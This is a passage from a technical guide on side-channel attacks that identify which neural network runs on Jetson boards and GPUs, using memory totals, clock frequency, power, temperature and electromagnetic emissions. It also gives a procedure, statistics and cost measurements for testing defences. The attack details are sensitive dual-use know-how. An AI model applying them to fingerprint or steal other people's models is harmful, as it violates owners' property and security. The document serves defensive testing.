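Contention remains in either case, because protected and unprotected memory use the same controller. Dagli and colleagues got their covert channel to work on Orin boards, which have protected memory regions and ARM's enclave technology, TrustZone. However, neither program ran inside an enclave, so the experiments do not measure how much an enclave would reduce the signal.

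### Using a separate device

Running the network on its own board hides both the totals and the contention from programs on other boards. The untrusted programs send images to that board and receive only results. A prepared 224 × 224 pixel image in three colours is about 150 kB and takes 1.2 ms to send over a gigabit connection. An uncompressed high-definition frame is about 6.2 MB and takes 50 ms, so the sending device should shrink the image first.

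The other programs can still time the replies and infer something about the network from its running time. The owner can delay every reply to fit a fixed schedule, as long as the application can wait for the slowest network. Someone with physical access can still record the board's electromagnetic emissions.

Keeping intruders out is more important on a dedicated board because, with no other programs running, its memory curve is as clean as in the experiments of Patwari and colleagues. Access to the memory totals should therefore already be restricted, or the totals kept constant, in case an attacker gets in through a maintenance account or a compromised update.

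## Testing a defence and counting its cost

Most published results for these defences show how badly one particular attack classifier did, but the owner of a Jetson needs to know how well a determined attacker could still do, and how much speed, memory and power the protection takes. Measuring this takes a board, a few days of recording and free software. Patwari and colleagues published their fingerprinting library on GitHub, so testers do not have to rebuild the attack from its description.

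### The procedure

1. Reproduce the attack on the undefended board, with the software and clock settings of the device in use.
2. Work out the chance level for the list of networks in the test.
3. Switch on the defence, record new traces and run the static attacker on them, using the classifier from step 1.
4. Retrain the classifier on labelled traces of the defended board, and test it on defended traces it has not seen.
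5. Let the retrained attacker average several runs, vote across them and discard the noisiest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with CPU and GPU load as well as memory.
7. Report every accuracy by family as well as overall, with the number of test traces.

Without step 1, a poorly reproduced attack can make a defence look effective. If the reproduced attack is right only 60% of the time on an undefended board, a later fall to 20% is weak evidence that the defence works. On a Nano in performance mode, the reproduction should come close to the published accuracy of 99% on known variants and 87.2% on unseen ones. Recording 3,200 runs of at least 8 seconds each takes over seven hours, and recording the defended set takes at least as long. A device that normally runs with variable clock speeds needs its own baseline. Patwari and colleagues observed similar memory curves with and without performance mode,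 but the curves differed in length.

The chance level is 12.5% only if the eight families are equally common. If one family is more common than the others, an attacker can exceed 12.5% without using a trace by always guessing that family. The test on unseen variants has five equally common families, so its chance level is 20%.

For step 4, the training and test traces should come from different sessions, preferably with a restart in between. Traces recorded minutes apart may share the same temperature and background memory use, and a classifier can learn those conditions instead of features of the network. If the noise depends on a secret key in each device, the attacker should train on boards with keys different from the target's. A second test with the same key on the training and target boards shows what happens if the key leaks.

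The retrained attacker should also choose the observation window again, because a defence that slows the network stretches the network's curve. A second type of classifier is also worth trying. For example, the small convolutional network that Horváth and colleagues trained on electromagnetic traces might detect a pattern that the time-series forest misses.

Step 5 tests for two weaknesses that call for opposite remedies. An attacker can compare runs and filter out dummy work that never changes, so *InferNet* (2023), which describes an attack using GPU profiles, lists dummy GPU work that varies from run to run among its countermeasures. But an attacker can also average runs to remove noise that varies independently, which is the argument for a fixed secret pattern. The tester should therefore average 10, 25 and 100 runs, and separately try to subtract a pattern learned on a practice board.

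The tester can discard noisy runs by measuring how far each trace lies from the nearest clean example and keeping the closest 5%, then report the accuracy on those. An attacker who keeps one trace in 20 and classifies 95% of the kept traces correctly needs less than three minutes of recording for each usable trace.

Results for each family need both recall and precision. Recall is the share of a family's traces that the classifier labels correctly, and precision is the share of traces labelled as that family that actually belong to it. Suppose a test of a defence uses 80 traces from each of eight families. The classifier labels all 80 VGG traces correctly, mislabels 9 others as VGG, and assigns the rest at random among the other seven families. Its overall accuracy is about 25%, but about 90% of its VGG labels are correct, so an owner of VGG16 has no protection. Patwari and colleagues found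 high precision but low recall for unseen DenseNets even without a defence.

### Why retraining decides the matter

A classifier trained on clean traces may fail because the defence has removed the information, or only because the information now looks different. If a defence turned every memory curve upside down, this classifier would probably fail, but one retrained on the inverted curves would do as well as before, since each curve would still belong to the same network.

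The best accuracy any attacker can reach from single traces is

A\* = Σ max P(f, t),

where the sum runs over all possible defended traces t, and the maximum picks the family f that is most likely to occur together with each trace. A real classifier can equal A\* but cannot beat it, apart from luck in a small test. The static attacker's accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on what the traces reveal, and often a very loose one. Retraining usually raises this bound. No experiment can show that A\* itself is low, which takes a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy.

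A harmless change can confuse a static classifier, as happened with the AlexNets that Patwari and colleagues adapted to CIFAR-10. Their AES experiment also used only a static classifier. They left testing against a stronger attacker to future work. Such an attacker might discard noisy traces, or use knowledge of the victim's image size or output labels to collect more realistic training data.

Some researchers have measured how much preparation helps an attacker. In Kim and colleagues' time-slice attack, preparing under different conditions lowered the attacker's F1 score, and preparing with the same number of background programs recovered about two thirds of the loss. Zhang and colleagues' frequency-based noise for video traffic stopped static classifiers at every setting, but stopped a retrained one only at the stronger settings.

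Cryptographers face a similar problem with dummy operations, which a program inserts at random to obscure the traces a key leaves in power consumption. These operations weaken classical statistical attacks. *Breaking Probabilistic Side-Channel Defenses* (Eskandarpour, Soltani and Jannati, 2026) presents a profiling attack against this defence, in which a model learns from example traces and treats each one as a sequence.

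A defence may make the attacker's work easier. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) concerns an attacker who tries to recover a network's input images from power readings. Computed noise substantially reduced a non-adaptive attacker's accuracy on selected images. A variant called the shadow defence sometimes failed, and in some cases helped the attacker.

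### How *Energon* dealt with noise

In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues identified transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from a GPU's power draw and temperature. They read both values from an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card, about seven times a second for two minutes, using NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which needs no administrator rights. They recorded 100 traces from each of eight language models, then trained a small convolutional network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with five different splits of the data.

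The classifier identified the correct model family, out of four, 89% of the time on average and 95% in the best of the five tests. Four of the eight models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering T5 would have been right half the time, assuming equal numbers of traces per model. On eight vision models, the average accuracy was 84.75%, lower than the "over 89%" in the abstract.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then ran matrix multiplications beside the language models, and the classifier's average accuracy was 89.25%. It fell only slightly with three or four processes at once. They do not state whether the classifier was trained on noisy traces, so either the extra work barely disturbed the signal or an attacker can train on noisy traces and lose almost no accuracy. In both cases, ordinary GPU activity gave little protection on that card. However, power and temperature respond to noise differently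 from a memory total, so this result does not show how well a retrained memory attack would work on a Nano.

### How many traces a claim needs

The lowest accuracy in the AES experiment, 16.9%, looks close to the chance level of 12.5%. Whether it differs from chance depends on the number of test traces, which Patwari and colleagues do not give for the noisy runs. Assume 640, the size of their clean test set. For an accuracy p measured on n traces, an approximate 95% interval is

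p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.169 and n = 640, the margin is 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 14% to 20%, all of it above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The classifier got about 108 traces right, compared with the 80 expected from guessing. Some information probably came through the noise, even to a classifier that had not been trained on it.

With fewer than about 280 traces, the interval would include 12.5% and this conclusion would no longer hold. The formula also assumes independent traces, but repeated runs of one network on one board may not be independent.

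The 21.4% on unseen variants is higher, but it is weaker evidence. If that test used 500 traces, as the clean one did, the interval runs from about 18% to 25%, which includes the test's 20% chance level.

A defender can use the same formula to plan a test. If the retrained attacker really does no better than 12.5%, about 670 traces give a margin of 2.5 points. A margin of one point takes about 4,200 traces, or more than nine hours of 8-second runs. With only 50 traces, the margin would be about 9 points, too wide to separate a good defence from a mediocre one. Each family has fewer traces than the whole test, so its interval is wider than the overall one. With 80 traces for a family, a recall of 12.5% has a margin of about 7 points.

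### Signals that remain when memory is hidden

An ordinary program can read the CPU's clock frequency as well as the CPU and GPU load. Linux raises this frequency when the processor is busy and lowers it when the processor is idle, following a rule called a governor. In *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (2023), Malan, Peluso and colleagues used the frequency to identify networks on two types of ARM core. Their board was a Jetson TX2, but one of the cores was the Cortex-A57, which the Nano also uses.

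Continuous inference drives the clock to its maximum whichever network is running, so watching the frequency alone did not reveal the network. Instead, the attacker sent requests to the victim's inference service and paused after each answer. A fast network leaves the processor idle for more of the time, so the governor sets a different frequency than it would for a slow one. The attacker used pauses of 5, 20, 50 and 100 ms, running each setting for 10 seconds, while malware on the device read the frequency every 10 ms. The attacker also needed an identical board for training.

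On the A57, the classifier picked the right one of 12 networks 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.2% depending on the governor. The classifier identified individual networks, including four sizes of MobileNet-V1, so it revealed more than the architecture family. Malan and colleagues ran all the networks on the CPU and did not test GPU inference, which might leave a weaker signal in the CPU's clock.

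Locking the clocks at their maximum should remove this signal, but it uses more power and produces more heat. An attacker who can send requests can still time the answers. The 12 networks took between 3.6 and 89 ms per inference on the A57, so an attacker could tell many of them apart by response time alone unless the device answers on a fixed schedule.

Ordinary users can also read the temperature through tegrastats. Patwari and colleagues left it out because heat from one run carries over into the next. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoided this by letting the GPU cool to 28 °C between recordings, and argue that a real attacker would not need to wait if the victim runs the same network continuously. They suggest letting only administrators read the power and temperature sensors while leaving GPU use and memory use visible. On a Jetson, that would block the readings their attack uses but not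 those the 2022 attack uses. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable such readings for more security-sensitive uses.

No software restriction hides electromagnetic radiation. Horváth and colleagues placed a probe above the Nano's chip and recorded the radiation while the GPU ran one of 15 networks. They made eight copies of each network with different random weights and kept three for testing, so the classifier was tested on weights it had not been trained on. It identified the network from a single trace in 99% of 900 tests, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

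The experimental conditions helped the attacker. Horváth and colleagues used the same board for training and attack, and the board sent the oscilloscope a signal just before inference started. The GPU also ran at 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its maximum clock speed. A real attacker would need physical access and an identical board for training, but a short visit might be enough because the attack needs only one trace. Someone who stays longer and already knows the architecture could also recover the weights, as in *BarraCUDA*. Shielding the board or adding electromagnetic noise might help against both attacks, but a constant memory pool would help against neither.

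The networks within each family produced similar radiation patterns and differed mainly in how long they ran. Running time also matters in the attacks that use memory, CPU frequency and GPU time slices. A tester should therefore record running time as a separate signal and train one classifier on it alone.

### Measuring the cost on a Nano

Published overheads are often too vague to plan with. For instance, the overview of defences by Mohammadi and colleagues reports that noise injection uses more power, cache partitioning more memory, and decoy accesses more time, but it mostly doesn't give amounts. An owner has to measure those on the board itself, with the largest network it will run.

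| Cost | Where to measure it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | A timer in the inference program | Median, 99th percentile and longest inference; time from launch to first result |
| Free memory | `MemAvailable` in `/proc/meminfo` | Lowest value during the test |
| Swapping | `pswpin` and `pswpout` in `/proc/vmstat` | Pages moved in and out during the test |
| Energy | The board's power sensors or an external meter | Joules per image |
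| Heat | Temperatures and clock speeds in tegrastats | Temperature once it is stable; any drop in clock speed |
| Model accuracy | The same labelled images with and without the defence | Share of correct answers; number of answers that changed |

CUDA usually returns control to a program before the GPU has finished, so the timer must wait for the GPU. Otherwise, it will measure only the time needed to start the work. The first few inferences are slower than the rest, so their times should be reported separately.

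A defence can cause serious delays that don't show in the median. At 20 frames a second, it might add 1 ms to most inferences but delay one in a hundred by 60 ms, so the camera would miss a deadline every five seconds. A tester needs about 3,000 inferences, or two and a half minutes at this rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing a delay that affects one inference in a thousand. Delays caused by swapping may be rarer and require a test of several hours.

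`MemAvailable` is more useful than the plain count of free memory because it includes file copies that the kernel can drop when a program needs the space. tegrastats also reports the number and size of the largest free blocks. Patwari and colleagues found that this figure changed too little to help their attack, but an owner can use it to detect when an injector has broken free memory into pieces too small for some large allocations.

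An energy test should average the board's power draw over at least a minute, since an injector may keep working between images. If the board draws 5.0 W without the defence and 5.6 W with it, at 20 images a second, each image uses 0.28 J instead of 0.25 J, or 12% more. The Nano has a default 10 W mode and a 5 W mode. A defence that fits comfortably within the 10 W limit may slow the network in 5 W mode, so the test should use the same mode as the finished product.

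Heat carried over between runs spoiled temperature as a signal for Patwari and colleagues, but it is part of what the owner wants to measure. The board should run continuously in its own casing until its temperature stops rising. If the clock speed then drops, the owner should measure latency again. Alternating defended and undefended runs keeps gradual warming from skewing the comparison.

Noise, memory pools and isolation should not change the network's answers, so any difference points to a fault. Compiling a network differently or storing its weights in 16 bits can change a few answers through rounding.

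Overhead should be measured separately from attack recordings, because running tegrastats at the attack's 1 ms interval itself takes processor time. The default of one reading a second is enough to follow memory and temperature. The security and overhead tests must use identical defence settings. Otherwise, a noise injector could pass the security test at a strong setting and the overhead test at a quiet one, even if no single setting passes both.

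### Which tests the published defences passed

The table applies the procedure to defences with published results. "Passed" means the attack's accuracy fell to about chance level, or the layers it recovered were mostly wrong. A dash marks a test with no known result. Two requirements have no column because only the AES experiment met them. It combined memory, CPU and GPU readings and examined the results by family.

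| Defence and test setting | Original attack | Retrained attacker | Averaging or filtering | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES program beside the network, Jetson Nano (Patwari and colleagues) | Nearly passed with 100 MB of text: 16.9% accuracy | — | — | — |
| AdvProtego's computed noise, desktop GPU | Passed: 156.7% layer error rate | — | Weakened: 89% after the best filter | 0.09% longer inference |
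| Computed noise in power readings, shared FPGA (*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*) | Attack weakened on selected images; one variant sometimes helped it | — | — | — |
| Differentially private noise, video traffic (Zhang and colleagues) | Passed at every setting by the frequency-based noise | Passed at the strongest settings | — | — |
| Noise in performance counters, cloud server (Lou and colleagues) | Passed: about 2% accuracy | — | — | Programs about 3% slower; about 7% more CPU use |
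| Constant bandwidth, FPGA accelerator (Banerjee and colleagues) | Passed for layer boundaries | — | — | 14.6% longer inference |
| *NeuroPlug*, simulation | — | — | Passed in its designers' calculations | 1.58 mm² of chip area; 130 mW |
| NeurObfuscator, desktop GPU (Li and colleagues) | Passed: 244% layer error rate | Failed: *NeuroUnlock* learned to reverse the changes | — | 2% longer inference |
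| Compiler tuning, data-centre GPU (Trawicki and colleagues) | Attack weakened: fidelity fell from 0.222 to 0.126 for YOLOv4 | — | — | 83 GPU-hours of tuning for all models |
| Footprint flattening, separate graphics cards | Passed: chance level | — | — | — |
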